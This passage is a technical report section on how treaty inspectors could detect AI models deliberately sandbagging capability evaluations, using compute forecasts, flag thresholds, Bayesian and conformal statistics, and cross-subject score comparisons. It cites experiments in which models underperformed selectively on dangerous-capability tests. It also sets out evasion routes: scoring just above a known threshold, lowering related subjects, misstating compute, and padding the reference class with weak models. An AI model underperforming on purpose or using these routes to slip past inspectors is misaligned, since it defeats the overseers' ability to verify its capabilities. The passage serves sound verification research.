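By September 2026, Mertens and colleagues' curve was 18 months old, because their data ends in March 2025, when the public leaderboard that supplied most of it closed. Even if algorithmic progress is only threefold a year, a curve that old is off by 0.72 orders of magnitude, more than one standard deviation of honest models' residuals. The error is smaller on tests where attainable scores have barely changed, as Zhang and colleagues found for four of their six benchmarks.

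The inspector could raise an old curve by an assumed rate of progress, but any error in the rate produces a larger error in the curve as time passes. Over 18 months, assuming sixfold progress a year instead of threefold changes the result by 0.45 orders of magnitude, and assuming 20-fold changes it by 1.2. Over six months, the differences are only 0.15 and 0.4. Retesting the reference class every few months therefore helps the inspector more than a better estimate of the annual rate would.

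### When the curve is too new for the developer

The newest curve causes the opposite problem, because it can make an honest model built with older methods seem to underperform deliberately. If a state's laboratory is 18 months behind and efficiency rises sixfold a year, its honest model will score about 70% when the curve predicts 85%, as if it had been trained with a fifteenth of the compute. GPT-3 would look badly sandbagged by 2025 standards. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released five years after GPT-3 and trained with about the same compute, does substantially better on MMLU.

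How long a laboratory stays behind depends on what it can copy. MIRI's analysis lists several reasons why followers catch up quickly: they know that the result is possible, they may learn the leader's methods, and they can train on the leading model's outputs. A single developer can also improve quickly. In MIRI's comparison of two Alibaba models, Qwen3-30B-A3B, released about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, outperformed it with a tenth of the training compute. But the newer model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and the two base models were about equally capable.

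If export controls or company policies cut a state off from leading models, it has fewer of these shortcuts. It may also be short of compute, which would slow it further if gains depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a method with large benefits at scale can look unremarkable in small experiments, so a laboratory with few chips could overlook it. A state under inspection has a reason to exaggerate these difficulties, because the inspector will expect a lower score if the state appears further behind.

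### Choosing a vintage and bounding a rival's efficiency

The prediction should use the curve as of the date when the developer settled its training and post-training methods. A large run can take several months, and a government may take several more to hand over the model. An inspector who used the submission date would expect the model to benefit from methods that the developer could not have used. The chip records that establish the training compute should also show when each stage began.

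Because the rival's methods remain uncertain, the inspector could compare the submission with two curves, one for a developer with current methods and an older one for a developer with the longest plausible lag. Suppose the newest curve predicts 85%, the curve from 18 months earlier predicts 70%, and the submission scores 55%. The submission then falls short of the newest curve by a factor of about 90 in effective compute. With algorithmic progress of sixfold a year, an 18-month lag explains a factor of 15 and leaves about 6, a shortfall that roughly one honest model in ten would match or exceed. If the inspector can show that the developer is at most six months behind, the lag explains only a factor of 2.4 and leaves about 37. If the residuals are normal, fewer than one honest model in a hundred would fall that far short.

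The best evidence about the lag probably comes from models the developer released before it had any reason to look weak. Downloadable models are useful here because outsiders can test them on current benchmarks, and companies that publish them usually want to impress. If the residuals are independent, averaging four such models would measure the developer's usual efficiency to within about 0.63/√4 = 0.31 orders of magnitude, or a factor of two. The inspector would need to know how much compute each model used, and versions fine-tuned from the same base model would not count as separate evidence.

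Public models may be a poor guide to how well a secret state laboratory's models should perform for their training compute. The laboratory could have worse engineers than the country's leading companies, or it could have access to all their methods and to better data. Published papers, the training code, and staff who have moved between the laboratory and the companies could help the inspector judge which is more likely.

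Harack and colleagues suggest rerunning the submitter's training code at small scale. The inspector could also compare these reruns with runs of a standard public recipe. The reruns would use different data, so they would not show the effect of the submitter's own data. If Epoch AI is right that much of recent progress comes from data, a developer with ordinary code and excellent data would look less efficient than it is, and the inspector would expect too low a score from its model.

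The reruns need to cover several sizes, because one small run cannot show whether the submitter's advantage grows with compute. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, the transformer was only several times more efficient than the LSTM at the smallest scale, but they infer a factor of about 350 at 10^22 FLOP. If a submitter had secretly made a comparable advance, small reruns would greatly understate its advantage over the public recipe. The expected score would then be too low, and a heavily suppressed model could still reach it.

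## Choosing the shortfall that triggers a flag

Some honest models also fall short of the forecast, so the inspector has to decide how large a shortfall to tolerate. Lowering this threshold catches more concealment but also flags more honest models. The usual approach is to choose an acceptable false-alarm rate, which is the share of honest models that get flagged, and then work out how much concealment the resulting threshold would detect.

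### A worked example

Suppose the inspector expects a submission to score 70% on MMLU-Pro, corrected for guessing. Honest models scatter around the forecast with a standard deviation of 0.63 orders of magnitude, and scores rise by 0.789 logits for each tenfold increase in compute. Both figures come from the regression by Mertens and colleagues, as the previous section explained. Assume for now that the scatter is normal and that the inspector knows everything else exactly. (The thresholds, probabilities and combined errors in this section are its own arithmetic, except where it names a source for them.)

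If honest models' deviations from the forecast are normally distributed, 1% of these models fall more than 2.326 standard deviations below it. That is 2.326 × 0.63 = 1.47 orders of magnitude of compute, or a factor of about 29. Multiplying 1.47 by the slope gives a drop of 1.16 logits. The forecast score of 70% has a logit of 0.85, so the threshold is −0.31 logits, or a score of 42%. An inspector who flags every submission with this forecast that scores below 42% will flag about one honest model in 100.

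The power of a threshold is the share of submissions concealing their performance that it flags. Suppose a submitter suppresses a model tenfold, so that it scores as if it had a tenth of its training compute. The average model would then fall 1 order of magnitude below the forecast, 0.47 orders short of the threshold. A given model would cross the threshold only if its unsuppressed performance was already at least 0.47/0.63 = 0.74 standard deviations below the forecast, as it is for about 23% of models. With hundredfold suppression, the average model falls well past the threshold, and the inspector flags about 80% of models.

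| False-alarm rate | Shortfall that triggers a flag | Score at the threshold | Tenfold suppression flagged | Hundredfold suppression flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 11-fold | 51% | 48% | 94% |
| 1% | 29-fold | 42% | 23% | 80% |
| 0.1% | 88-fold | 33% | 7% | 53% |

The check therefore detects very heavy suppression reasonably well but anything milder poorly. Even with a 5% false-alarm rate, an inspector would flag only 19% of models suppressed threefold.

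These figures assume that the submitter ignores the threshold when choosing how much to suppress performance. A submitter who knows the threshold can run the benchmark before submitting, train the model to score 43%, and pass. The threshold then limits how much the submitter can hide, but a flag becomes unlikely. For a model of average efficiency, the limit is a factor of 29 in compute. A model in the most efficient tenth performs as if it had at least 6.4 times its actual compute, so its owner could hide a factor of about 190 or more. The inspector can make this harder by keeping the choice of benchmark and the exact threshold secret, although a cautious submitter could leave a margin.

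### How likely concealment is after a flag

The probability that a flagged model is sandbagged depends on how common sandbagging is among submissions (the prior) as well as on the false-alarm rate, so a 1% false-alarm rate does not make that probability 99%. If 50 of 1,000 submissions are suppressed tenfold and the other 950 are honest, the 1% threshold flags on average about 11.5 of the suppressed models and 9.5 of the honest ones, so about 55% of the flagged models are sandbagged. If the 50 were suppressed a hundredfold instead, the threshold would flag about 40 of them, and the proportion would rise to 81%.

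The general formula is Bayes' rule:

P(concealment | flag) = (prior × power) / (prior × power + (1 − prior) × false-alarm rate)

| Prior probability of concealment | After a flag, if concealment is tenfold | After a flag, if concealment is hundredfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 19% | 45% |
| 5% | 55% | 81% |
| 20% | 85% | 95% |
| 50% | 96% | 99% |

Nobody has data to estimate the prior probability of concealment. A government that distrusts its rival might start at 50% and a neutral member of a treaty body at 1%, so they would draw very different conclusions from the same flag. They could more easily agree on the ratio of power to false-alarm rate, which measures how strongly the flag favours concealment over honesty. At the 1% threshold, this ratio is 23 for tenfold suppression and 80 for hundredfold suppression. An inspector could report these ratios and let each government apply its own prior.

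The probabilities in the table are also averages over all flagged models, including some with shortfalls far larger than the threshold. A submission that only just crosses the 1% threshold, a 29-fold shortfall, provides weaker evidence. A result at that threshold is about 11 times as likely under tenfold suppression as under honesty, and about 10 times as likely under hundredfold suppression. With a 5% prior, the probability of concealment is a little over a third. The inspector should therefore report the size of the shortfall along with the flag.

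All of this assumes that honest submissions resemble the reference class. If the reference class omits the worst-performing honest models, the true false-alarm rate is higher than estimated, and a flag is weaker evidence of dishonesty.

### Adding the other errors

So far, we have only counted the uncertainty from differences between one developer's models. A real inspector would also be unsure about the training compute, the developer's usual efficiency, the age of its methods and the measured score. If these errors are independent and equally likely to go in either direction, they partly cancel. The inspector can combine them in quadrature, by squaring the standard deviations, adding the squares and taking the square root.

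| Source of error | Assumption | Standard deviation (orders of magnitude) | Share of total variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differences between one developer's models | Spread from the regression | 0.63 | 53% |
| Developer's usual efficiency | Unknown, but like that of the ten main developers | 0.46 | 28% |
| Age of the methods | Anywhere from 0 to 18 months, with efficiency rising sixfold a year | 0.34 | 15% |
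| Training compute | Correct to within a factor of two 95% of the time | 0.15 | 3% |
| Test sampling | 1,000 questions | 0.09 | 1% |
| All combined | | 0.87 | 100% |

The figure for methods comes from treating every age in the 18-month range as equally likely and assuming that the inspector bases the forecast on the middle of the range. Sixfold annual progress amounts to 1.17 orders of magnitude over 18 months. Dividing that width by √12 gives the standard deviation of a uniform distribution, about 0.34 orders of magnitude. The figure for test sampling is based on 1,000 questions, which measure a score near 70% with a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. With only 100 questions, the standard error would be about 4.6 points, equivalent to about 0.3 orders of magnitude of compute.

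A combined spread of 0.87 raises the 1% threshold from a 29-fold shortfall to about 105-fold and lowers the score at the threshold from 42% to 32%. The inspector would now flag 12% of models suppressed tenfold and 49% of those suppressed a hundredfold. With a 5% prior, the probability of concealment after a flag drops to 39% for tenfold suppression and 72% for hundredfold suppression.

Differences between models contribute most to the total, and the inspector can do least about them. Knowing the training compute exactly and having unlimited test questions would lower the threshold only from 105-fold to about 95-fold. Learning the developer's usual efficiency would lower it to about 52-fold, and also learning the age of the developer's methods would lower it to about 33-fold. Once the compute figure is accurate to within a factor of two, the inspector gains more from studying the developer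 than from refining the figure.

The total is rough and probably counts some uncertainty twice, because a developer with old methods will also appear to have low efficiency, and because the spread of 0.63 already includes some errors in public compute figures. But it leaves out the slope's standard error of 0.192, which matters when the submission is larger than the models behind the forecast. This adds an error of about 0.24 orders of magnitude when the submission is one order of magnitude above the middle of the reference class, and about 0.49 when it is two orders above, which is more than the uncertainty about the developer's efficiency.

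This calculation should exclude deliberate misstatement of compute, because that always favours the submitter. If a submitter declares a tenth of the true compute, a hundredfold suppression looks like a tenfold one, and in the original example the chance of a flag at the 1% threshold drops from 80% to 23%. The chip records discussed earlier have to be used to rule out misstatement.

### Larger models

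The slope was only 0.467 for the 61 larger models from major developers. Its effect on the threshold depends on how widely those models scatter around their own trend, which Mertens and colleagues do not report.

Large models may scatter as widely in score as the others. A spread of 0.63 orders of magnitude at the average slope equals 0.50 logits, which equals 1.06 orders of magnitude at the flatter slope. In that case, the 1% threshold would stay at a score of 42%, but this score would correspond to a shortfall of about 300-fold. The inspector would flag only 8% of models suppressed tenfold and 33% of models suppressed a hundredfold. With a 5% prior, the probability of concealment after a flag would be 30% for tenfold suppression and 63% for hundredfold suppression.

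Alternatively, large models might scatter as widely in compute as the others, with a standard deviation of 0.63 orders of magnitude. The 1% threshold then stays at 29-fold, and the power is the same as in the first example. But a 29-fold shortfall lowers the score only from 70% to 54%, so differences in prompting or answer formatting could more easily push an honestly submitted model below the threshold.

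A large submission that scores 50% would pass under the first assumption and fail under the second.

### Limits of a small reference class

All these thresholds are based on a normal distribution, but a distribution with a heavier tail could have the same 10th and 90th percentiles. One example is Student's t distribution with four degrees of freedom, which is also bell-shaped but produces extreme values more often. If honest models followed it, the thresholds for false-alarm rates of 5%, 1% and 0.1% would be about 13-fold, 94-fold and 6,000-fold, compared with 11-fold, 29-fold and 88-fold under the normal distribution. The choice of distribution barely affects the 5% threshold, but it changes the 0.1% threshold so much that neither estimate of it is very reliable.

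The inspector can avoid choosing a curve by ranking the submission against honest models. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, study a method of this kind. Applied to this check, it gives

p = (1 + k) / (n + 1)

Here n is the number of reference models, and k is how many of them fall at least as far below the forecast as the submission does. If the submission is honest and comes from the same population as the reference models, it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking by shortfall. The chance that p is 5% or less is then at most 5%, whatever the distribution of shortfalls.

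But as Bates and colleagues point out, p can never be smaller than 1/(n + 1) with n reference models. With 61 reference models, the smallest possible p is 1/62, or about 1.6%, even if the submission scores far below all of them. The inspector needs at least 99 reference models to certify a false-alarm rate of 1%, and 999 to certify 0.1%.

In practice the limit is tighter, because the models used to fit the forecast will lie closer to it than new models do. Bates and colleagues solve this by fitting the forecast on one part of the data and ranking new models against the rest. An inspector who kept 30 of the 61 models for ranking could certify nothing below 1/31, or 3.2%. Bates and colleagues also mention other ways to hold out data that may waste less of it but need more computation.

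The guarantee also holds only on average over the reference classes an inspector might get. If the inspector flags a submission only when it falls below all 61 reference models, the average false-alarm rate is 1.6%. But in about one in six reference classes, the true rate exceeds 3% because the class contains, by chance, no very weak models. To be 90% sure that the true rate is at most 1%, the inspector would need about 230 reference models.

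Bates and colleagues offer a correction that makes the guarantee hold for most individual users, though it reduces power. They tested it on several datasets, including one of mammography records, where they aimed to keep false discoveries at 20% of flagged cases. With the ordinary method, the share reached 28.6% at the 90th percentile of their runs. The correction lowered that to 17%, but it also lowered the average share of true outliers detected from 17.6% to 5.9%.

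Adding more models helps only if they are independent. In Mertens and colleagues' data, 770 of the leaderboard's models descend from 211 base models. If each base model counts once, ranking all of them could certify a rate no lower than about 0.5%. Most of these base models are also too small to compare with a leading laboratory's submission.

A reference class can also contain undetected sandbagged models. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) explains why such contamination makes rank-based tests conservative, so that they raise fewer false alarms than they allow for but miss more outliers. If one of the 61 models is sandbagged and scores below the submission, the smallest possible p rises from 1.6% to 3.2%. A state whose own models belong to the reference class could exploit this by contributing a few weak ones.

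Repeated inspections make a false alarm more likely. If a treaty body tests 20 honest models a year at a 1% false-alarm rate, it has an 18% chance of flagging at least one. At a 5% rate, the chance is 64%. The risk also grows if the inspector tests one model on many benchmarks and flags it for failing any of them, so the inspector should decide in advance which result will count.

### Why more benchmarks help only a little

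Averaging a model's scores across many benchmarks reduces the spread caused by random errors that differ between tests, such as an unlucky selection of questions. But poor data or a mistake early in training will probably lower the model's scores on most tests, so averaging won't remove the effect.

Suppose that a model's deviations from the forecast on any two benchmarks have a correlation of 0.7 (an invented figure), and that the spread on each benchmark is 0.63. The spread of the average over m benchmarks is then

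0.63 × √(0.7 + 0.3/m)

With six benchmarks, the spread is 0.55 and the 1% threshold drops from 29-fold to about 19-fold. An unlimited number of benchmarks would lower it only to about 17-fold, so most of the benefit comes from the first few.

Some benchmarks may weaken the check. Zhang and colleagues broke scores on six benchmarks into statistical components, which are patterns of models doing better or worse on several tests together. The first three explained about 95% of the variation, but only the first rose clearly with pre-training compute. A benchmark that mostly reflects the other two adds scatter that compute cannot predict. Mathematics is also a poor choice because its wider spread of 0.89 orders of magnitude raises the 1% threshold to about 118-fold. The inspector should choose benchmarks on which honest models' scores follow compute closely, and give them more weight in the average.

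### The submitter's earlier models

A developer's record can narrow the spread more than extra benchmarks. If the inspector knows nothing about the developer's efficiency, the spread is 0.78 orders of magnitude before adding the smaller errors, and the 1% threshold is about 65-fold. Data from four independent earlier models with known compute would lower the threshold below 40-fold. If the developer also keeps its training recipe stable, its models may vary much less than the 0.63 found across major developers. With a spread of 0.3 (another invented figure), the 1% threshold would be only 5-fold, and the inspector would flag 84% of models suppressed tenfold.

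Anti-doping authorities use this approach with athletes. The International Testing Agency's guide *The Athlete Biological Passport (ABP)* (2026) explains that testers monitor each athlete's blood and urine markers against that athlete's own normal values. Testers took 56 blood samples from the tennis player Simona Halep between 2013 and 2023, and 51 of them counted in her case, according to National Law Review. An AI developer might release only a few independently trained models in the same period, and would change its methods between them.

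Comparing a model with the developer's earlier ones works only if the developer didn't sandbag those earlier models. A developer that has sandbagged every model since the treaty began will have a record of low efficiency, so its next sandbagged model will look normal by comparison. The inspector should therefore rely on models from before the treaty.

A series of submissions can also reveal suppression that is too mild to detect in one model. If a state suppresses ten independent models threefold each, their average shortfall is 0.48 orders of magnitude, and the standard error of that average is 0.63/√10 = 0.20. The average is then 2.4 standard errors below the forecast, which would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. But this calculation assumes the inspector knows the developer's normal efficiency from trusted models. Otherwise, the uncertainty of 0.46 about that efficiency remains,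 the shortfall is less than one standard deviation, and the state could simply be a mediocre developer.

### The costs of each error

If the inspector misses a sandbagged model, a state could break a treaty's capability limit while its rivals keep to it. The harm from flagging an honest model depends on what the flag leads to. A request for training logs takes up engineers' time and may expose commercial secrets. A formal accusation could damage the treaty, and a wrongly accused state has less reason to admit inspectors again.

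The inspector can include these costs in the threshold by acting only when

likelihood ratio > (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss) × ((1 − prior) / prior)

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the observed shortfall is under concealment than under honesty. Suppose the prior probability of concealment is 5%, concealment is always tenfold, and the spread is the original 0.63. If missing a sandbagged model is 20 times as bad as questioning an honest developer, the inspector should start asking questions at about a 3-fold shortfall, even though 22% of honest models would reach it. If a false accusation is as bad as a miss, the threshold for an accusation is about 47-fold. If a false accusation is five times as bad, the threshold is about 200-fold. Nobody can measure accurately how bad these errors are, but the example shows that a request for information and an accusation need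 different thresholds.

Anti-doping rules separate flagging an athlete from charging one. National Law Review reports that the athlete's passport produces an "Atypical Passport Finding" when a marker's value would have less than a 1 in 100 chance of occurring in a healthy athlete who is not doping. For an unusual sequence of values, the limit is 1 in 1,000. Experts must review either finding before a charge can follow. Even with that safeguard, Hailey (2011), writing about cycling, argued that doubts about the reliability and transparency of such indirect evidence undermine the legitimacy of violations based on it. An AI inspector's evidence would be weaker still, because the forecast depends on far fewer comparable cases.

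Nuclear inspectors also work with numerical targets. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* reports that in 1977 an advisory group proposed figures to the International Atomic Energy Agency that included probabilities of detection and false alarm. The group presented them as provisional guidelines for planning inspections and evaluating safeguards, and the agency accepted them on that basis. Targets for AI models would need to be at least as open to revision, because the spread they depend on will change as the reference class grows.

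### Two thresholds

It would be sensible to set the first threshold at a false-alarm rate of about 5% and use it only to trigger questions. In the original example, that means an 11-fold shortfall, or a score of 51%. The inspector could certify this rate by ranking the submitted model against as few as 19 comparable models, and the rate depends little on the shape of the distribution. If the prior probability of concealment is 5% and the concealment is tenfold, up to two-thirds of the flags would be false. The questions should therefore be routine and confidential, and the treaty should state in advance that they imply no wrongdoing.

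The second threshold, for a formal challenge, should be much stricter. In the same example, a nominal false-positive rate of 0.1% would put it at an 88-fold shortfall, or a score of 33%. But no existing reference class is large enough to confirm that rate, and a heavy tail could make the true rate several times higher. A formal challenge should therefore also require evidence from outside the benchmark forecast, such as chip records that contradict the declaration or a capability that reappears after fine-tuning.

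A rise in score after fine-tuning should also have to meet a strict standard before it triggers a flag. In the experiment by Taylor and colleagues, training also improved honest models, and the testers still believed that one of them, Baobab, was sandbagging on one test. They also missed a real sandbagger, Oak, because they had no time to train it on the tool-use tasks it was failing on purpose.

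After the first flag, an inspector's questions can change the statistical result without any new test. Suppose a submission has a 60-fold shortfall and the inspector begins with the combined spread of 0.87. About 2% of honest models would fall that far short, which justifies questions but not a challenge. If the developer's records and earlier models confirm the efficiency and the age of methods that the forecast assumed, the spread narrows to 0.65, and only about 0.3% of honest models would do as badly. If the records instead show that the methods were nine months older than assumed, sixfold annual progress explains a factor of 3.8. That leaves a shortfall of about 16-fold, which roughly 3% of honest models would match at the narrower spread.

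## Comparing one domain with the model's other scores

A submitter hiding a restricted capability has little reason to make its whole model look weak. A treaty might restrict what a model can do in virology but not in French or tax law, in which case the submitter needs to lower only the virology score. If it lowered the other scores too, they would look suspiciously low for the model's training compute, and few people would want to use the model.

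A check on the overall score sees almost nothing of this. Suppose 2% of the questions in a general exam concern virology, and the submitter trains the model to score 25% on them instead of 70%. The overall score falls from 70% to 69.1%. At the slope of 0.789 logits per tenfold increase in compute, that is a compute-equivalent shortfall of 1.13, when the threshold for a flag was 29 or more. (The calculations in this section are its own, except where it names a source.)

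The inspector can forecast the virology score better from the model's scores in other subjects than from compute, because a forecast from compute would have all the errors described so far. If a submitted model does well in chemistry, law and history, its training evidently worked, and it should do about as well in virology as honestly submitted models with similar scores in those subjects.

### Why the errors cancel

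Ruan and colleagues relate compute to benchmark scores in two steps. Each model has a few underlying capabilities, S, which grow with compute C according to S = θ log C + ν, where θ and ν differ between model families. Benchmark scores then depend only on S.

If a developer wastes half its compute, S is lower and all the scores fall together. An inspector who estimates S from the other scores doesn't need to know C, θ or ν, so a false compute declaration doesn't affect the comparison. The effect of old methods mostly cancels out too, but not completely, because mathematics scores have improved faster than others. The reference models should therefore be about as recent as the submission.

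### How closely scores move together

One way to measure this is principal component analysis, which finds the weighted average of benchmark scores that varies most between models, then the one that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on. Among 77 base models, Ruan and colleagues found that the first component explained nearly 80% of the variation and the first three about 97%. The first was roughly an average of all the scores, the second emphasised mathematics and coding, and the third mainly reflected programming. In the leaderboard data of Zhang and colleagues, three components again explained nearly all of the variation, and the attainable values of the second and third barely changed as compute rose.

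Later studies also found that one component dominates. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found a single factor that explained 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports that one factor explained 90% of the variation among 19 models on five benchmarks, but it also reports a correlation of only 0.04 between HumanEval, a programming test, and MMLU-Pro. That correlation may rest on very few models, but scores on some pairs of tests predict each other much less well than the overall percentage suggests.

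Scores might also move together only because bigger models do better at everything. If so, a model's other scores would add little to a forecast from compute. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) found that the dominant factor in leaderboard scores appears to be a proxy for model size. But size does not explain all of the correlation. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) reports that removing the effect of size from Kearns's data lowered the average correlation between tasks only from 0.64 to 0.48.

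Zhu's own experiment comes closest to what an inspector would do. Zhu took 96 configurations of recent models, each tested on 12 benchmarks, then hid one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other 11. For the four benchmarks that imitate paid work, release date and scale explained 46% of the variation in the hidden scores. A plain average of the other benchmarks explained 77%, and three factors extracted from them explained 81%. The typical error fell from 0.74 standard deviations with date and scale to 0.43 with the three factors. Adding other facts about the models to the three factors did not improve the predictions.

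These results may make the method look better than it is, because the other three work benchmarks remained among the predictors each time. Zhu acknowledges that hiding all four at once would have been a stricter test.

### The cross-benchmark shift test

Zhang and colleagues used a regression between two benchmarks to look for scores that were too high. AIME 2025 is a mathematics competition held in February 2025, and models released afterwards might have seen its questions in training. In slightly simplified notation, they fitted

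logit(y) = a + b × logit(m) + g × I + error

- y is a model's score on AIME 2025.
- m is the same model's score on MATH-500, an older set of mathematics problems.
- a allows for the difference in difficulty between the two tests.
- b is the number of logits by which the AIME score rises for each logit on MATH-500.
- I is 1 for models released after 6 February 2025 and 0 for earlier ones.
- g is the number of logits by which the later models exceed what their MATH-500 scores predict.

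The line is straight because both scores should follow sigmoid curves in log compute. If logit(y) = a₁ + b₁ log C and logit(m) = a₂ + b₂ log C, solving the second equation for log C and substituting into the first gives logit(y) as a linear function of logit(m), with slope b₁/b₂ and no compute term.

Leaked questions would make g positive. The estimate from 90 models was positive, but its p-value was 0.15, so a shift that large could easily occur by chance. Zhang and colleagues found no clear evidence of inflated scores but could not rule out a modest effect.

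To look for suppression, the inspector would replace y with the virology score and m with an average of the model's other scores, and set I to 1 for the submission and 0 for the reference models. Suppression would make g negative. With a single submission, g is its distance from the line fitted to the reference models, and the inspector has to judge that distance against the scatter of honest models. If a state submits ten models, the inspector can set I to 1 for all ten, and g becomes their average gap, which is easier to estimate precisely.

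Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024) developed a more flexible test for inflated scores, *ConStat*. They fit a smooth curve relating scores on two benchmarks, using 20 reference models and a random guesser, and get a p-value by repeatedly resampling the models and the questions. To test the method, they trained models on benchmark questions. ConStat detected 98% of the models whose inflated scores did not carry over to new questions of the same kind, compared with 71% for the best rival method. Their second benchmark always tested the same skill as the first, so the scores probably tracked each other more closely than virology scores track law scores.

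ConStat's reworded and newly written questions would also help detect suppression. If the submitter trained the model to fail only the published virology questions, it would score higher on new ones. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which introduced a widely used test of hazardous knowledge, describes 122 sensitive biology questions that its developers kept private. Two models scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. An inspector could keep a similar private set and compare a model's scores on the private and public questions.

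### A worked example

Suppose a submission's compute and its other scores both predict a virology score of 70%, corrected for guessing. The compute forecast has a spread of 0.69 logits, converted from the previous section's combined spread of 0.87 orders of magnitude. In Zhu's experiment, errors were about 58% as large when predicting from the three factors as when predicting from date and scale. Applying that ratio gives the forecast from other scores a spread of 0.40 logits.

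This spread is only illustrative, because Zhu's figures come from work tasks, not virology. An inspector would have to measure the spread in virology scores by giving the reference models the same questions as the submitted model.

With a 1% false-alarm rate and normally distributed errors, the compute forecast flags a virology score below 32%, and the forecast from the model's other scores flags one below 48%. The table shows how often each would catch a suppressed model.

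| Average virology score after suppression | Flagged by compute forecast | Flagged by forecast from other scores |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5% | 11% |
| 50% | 14% | 42% |
| 40% | 31% | 79% |
| 30% | 56% | 97% |

The advantage depends on the spread. If it were 0.6 logits instead of 0.4, the forecast from other scores would flag only 41% of the models whose scores were suppressed to 40%. Mild suppression also remains hard to detect. A drop of 10 points would usually go unflagged in this example, although the experiment by Taylor and colleagues counted a model as sandbagging if it hid at least 10 points on some test.

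### Experiments with selective underperformance

Van der Weij and colleagues (2024) showed early on that a model can fail selectively. According to *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), they instructed a model to answer wrongly if a correct answer might provide dangerous information, and it gave wrong answers to questions that it answered correctly under control instructions. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) says their work showed that leading models could underperform on evaluations of dangerous capabilities while keeping their general performance.

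The researchers told the model to fail, so the experiment does not show that models would do so unprompted. This limitation matters less to an inspector who distrusts the submitter, because the submitter can give the model the same instruction or train it to fail.

Later work has looked for signs of sandbagging in the answers themselves. *Option-Order Randomisation* reports that Llama-3-8B, when told to sandbag, chose answers largely by their position in the list. A tester can reveal this by shuffling the options, although a more capable model could imitate a normal pattern. Taylor and colleagues found that sandbagging was harder to detect in models trained to copy a real weaker model's answers. But if the submitter used this method for virology alone, the virology score would still be low compared with the rest. Taylor and colleagues also found that fine-tuning a model on tasks where it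 was not sandbagging did not remove the sandbagging elsewhere, so an inspector who fine-tunes the submission on chemistry would learn little about its virology ability.

In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) estimated each question's difficulty from many models' responses, then looked for models that failed easy questions while passing hard ones. At a 10% false-alarm rate, this caught at least 80% of the models they had told to behave differently only in one category or after a trigger phrase. This approach did not need a normal run of the suspect model for comparison. However, they tested whether models refused harmful requests, and the altered models were pretending to be more cautious, so the method may work less well on knowledge exams.

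*Propensities Please* (2026) notes that sandbagging is hard to detect because the model's true capability may be unknown. Its experiment avoids this problem by giving a model harmless questions under two descriptions, a plain one and one that presents them as a test of dangerous capability. The comparison uses only questions that the model got right under the plain description. An inspector could run the same test, but a submission trained to fail at virology itself might score the same under both descriptions.

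### Honest models with one weak subject

The main objection to comparing domains is that a model can have the same gap without being sandbagged. O'Brien and colleagues trained models on text filtered to remove hazardous biology. Those models had normal general scores but scored barely above chance on the hazardous biology. This test would flag them as readily as a sandbagged model.

Specialisation can have a similar effect. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) reports that CWM, a programming model, scored 65% on the chemistry part of WMDP. Another programming model, Qwen3-Coder, scored 66%, while two general models scored 73% and 77%. The chemistry part has only 408 questions, so each score has a margin of error of more than four points. CWM's low score might also reflect lower ability overall.

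*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a larger gap on the same chemistry test, with 62.4% for Beam and 78.2% for GLM-5.3. After correcting for guessing, Beam is 0.90 logits lower, close to the threshold of 0.93 in the worked example. But the flagging test compares a model's chemistry score with its scores in other domains, so if Beam is generally weaker than GLM-5.3, some or all of the gap would disappear.

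Refusals are easier to deal with because the inspector can count them. In the CWM comparison, gpt-oss-120b refused 1.7% of the chemistry questions and 0.6% of the biology questions, too few to matter much. If a model refuses a third of the questions, the inspector should report refusals separately from wrong answers and try to test a version that answers them.

Filtering is the hardest of these to allow for. If 10% of honest developers filter out virology data and the test flags all their models, the false-alarm rate is about 11%. If 5% of all submissions are suppressed to 40%, the probability that a flagged model is a suppressed one then falls from 81% without filtering to 28%.

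If the submitter declares a filtering policy before the inspection, the inspector can compare the submission with other filtered models. A low virology score is then no longer suspicious, but the inspector can't use it to distinguish a filtered model from a locked one. The submitter can hand over the filter and a sample of the training text so the inspector can check whether the filter removes what the submitter claims. Filtering before and during pre-training should also leave the base model weak in virology, whereas a lock added later would not. A virology filter cannot explain a gap in hacking ability. None of this rules out a second, unfiltered model, which the inspector would have to look for in the chip records.

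### Suppressing other subjects too

A submitter who expects this test can also lower the scores that the inspector uses for the prediction. Suppose the inspector predicts the virology score from the average of ten other subjects, with b equal to 1. The submitter lowers the virology score from 70% to 40%, a drop of 1.25 logits, and lowers the scores in three of the ten that are related to virology, such as microbiology and genetics, by the same amount. The average falls by 0.38 logits, so the predicted virology score falls to 62%, and the chance of a flag drops from 79% to 45%.

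The inspector could leave biology out of the average, but scores in less related subjects may predict the virology score less accurately. The inspector could also check whether the model's microbiology and genetics scores are lower than expected.

If the submitter lowers the model's scores equally in every subject, the gap disappears and the test flags only the usual 1% of models. The question-by-question method has the same weakness, so to catch uniform sandbagging, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues rely on an earlier estimate of the model's ability. The compute forecast would still flag about 31% of models whose scores were lowered this much in every subject.

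The submitter may do better with a compromise, such as lowering virology to 40% and everything else from 70% to 55%. The forecast from other scores then flags about 21% of such models, and the compute forecast flags about 8%. The submitter would have a good chance of passing both, but the model would look mediocre at everything.

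## Telling concealment from a poor training run after a flag

After a flag, the inspector has a low score and several possible causes. It can start with steps that take days and need nobody's permission, then move to steps that take months and intrude on the submitter. In order of cost, it can recheck its own figures, ask for an explanation, run more tests on the model, obtain the training records, and compare the submission with the version the submitter itself uses. (The calculations in this section are its own, except where it names a source.)

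### Rechecking the figures and asking for an explanation

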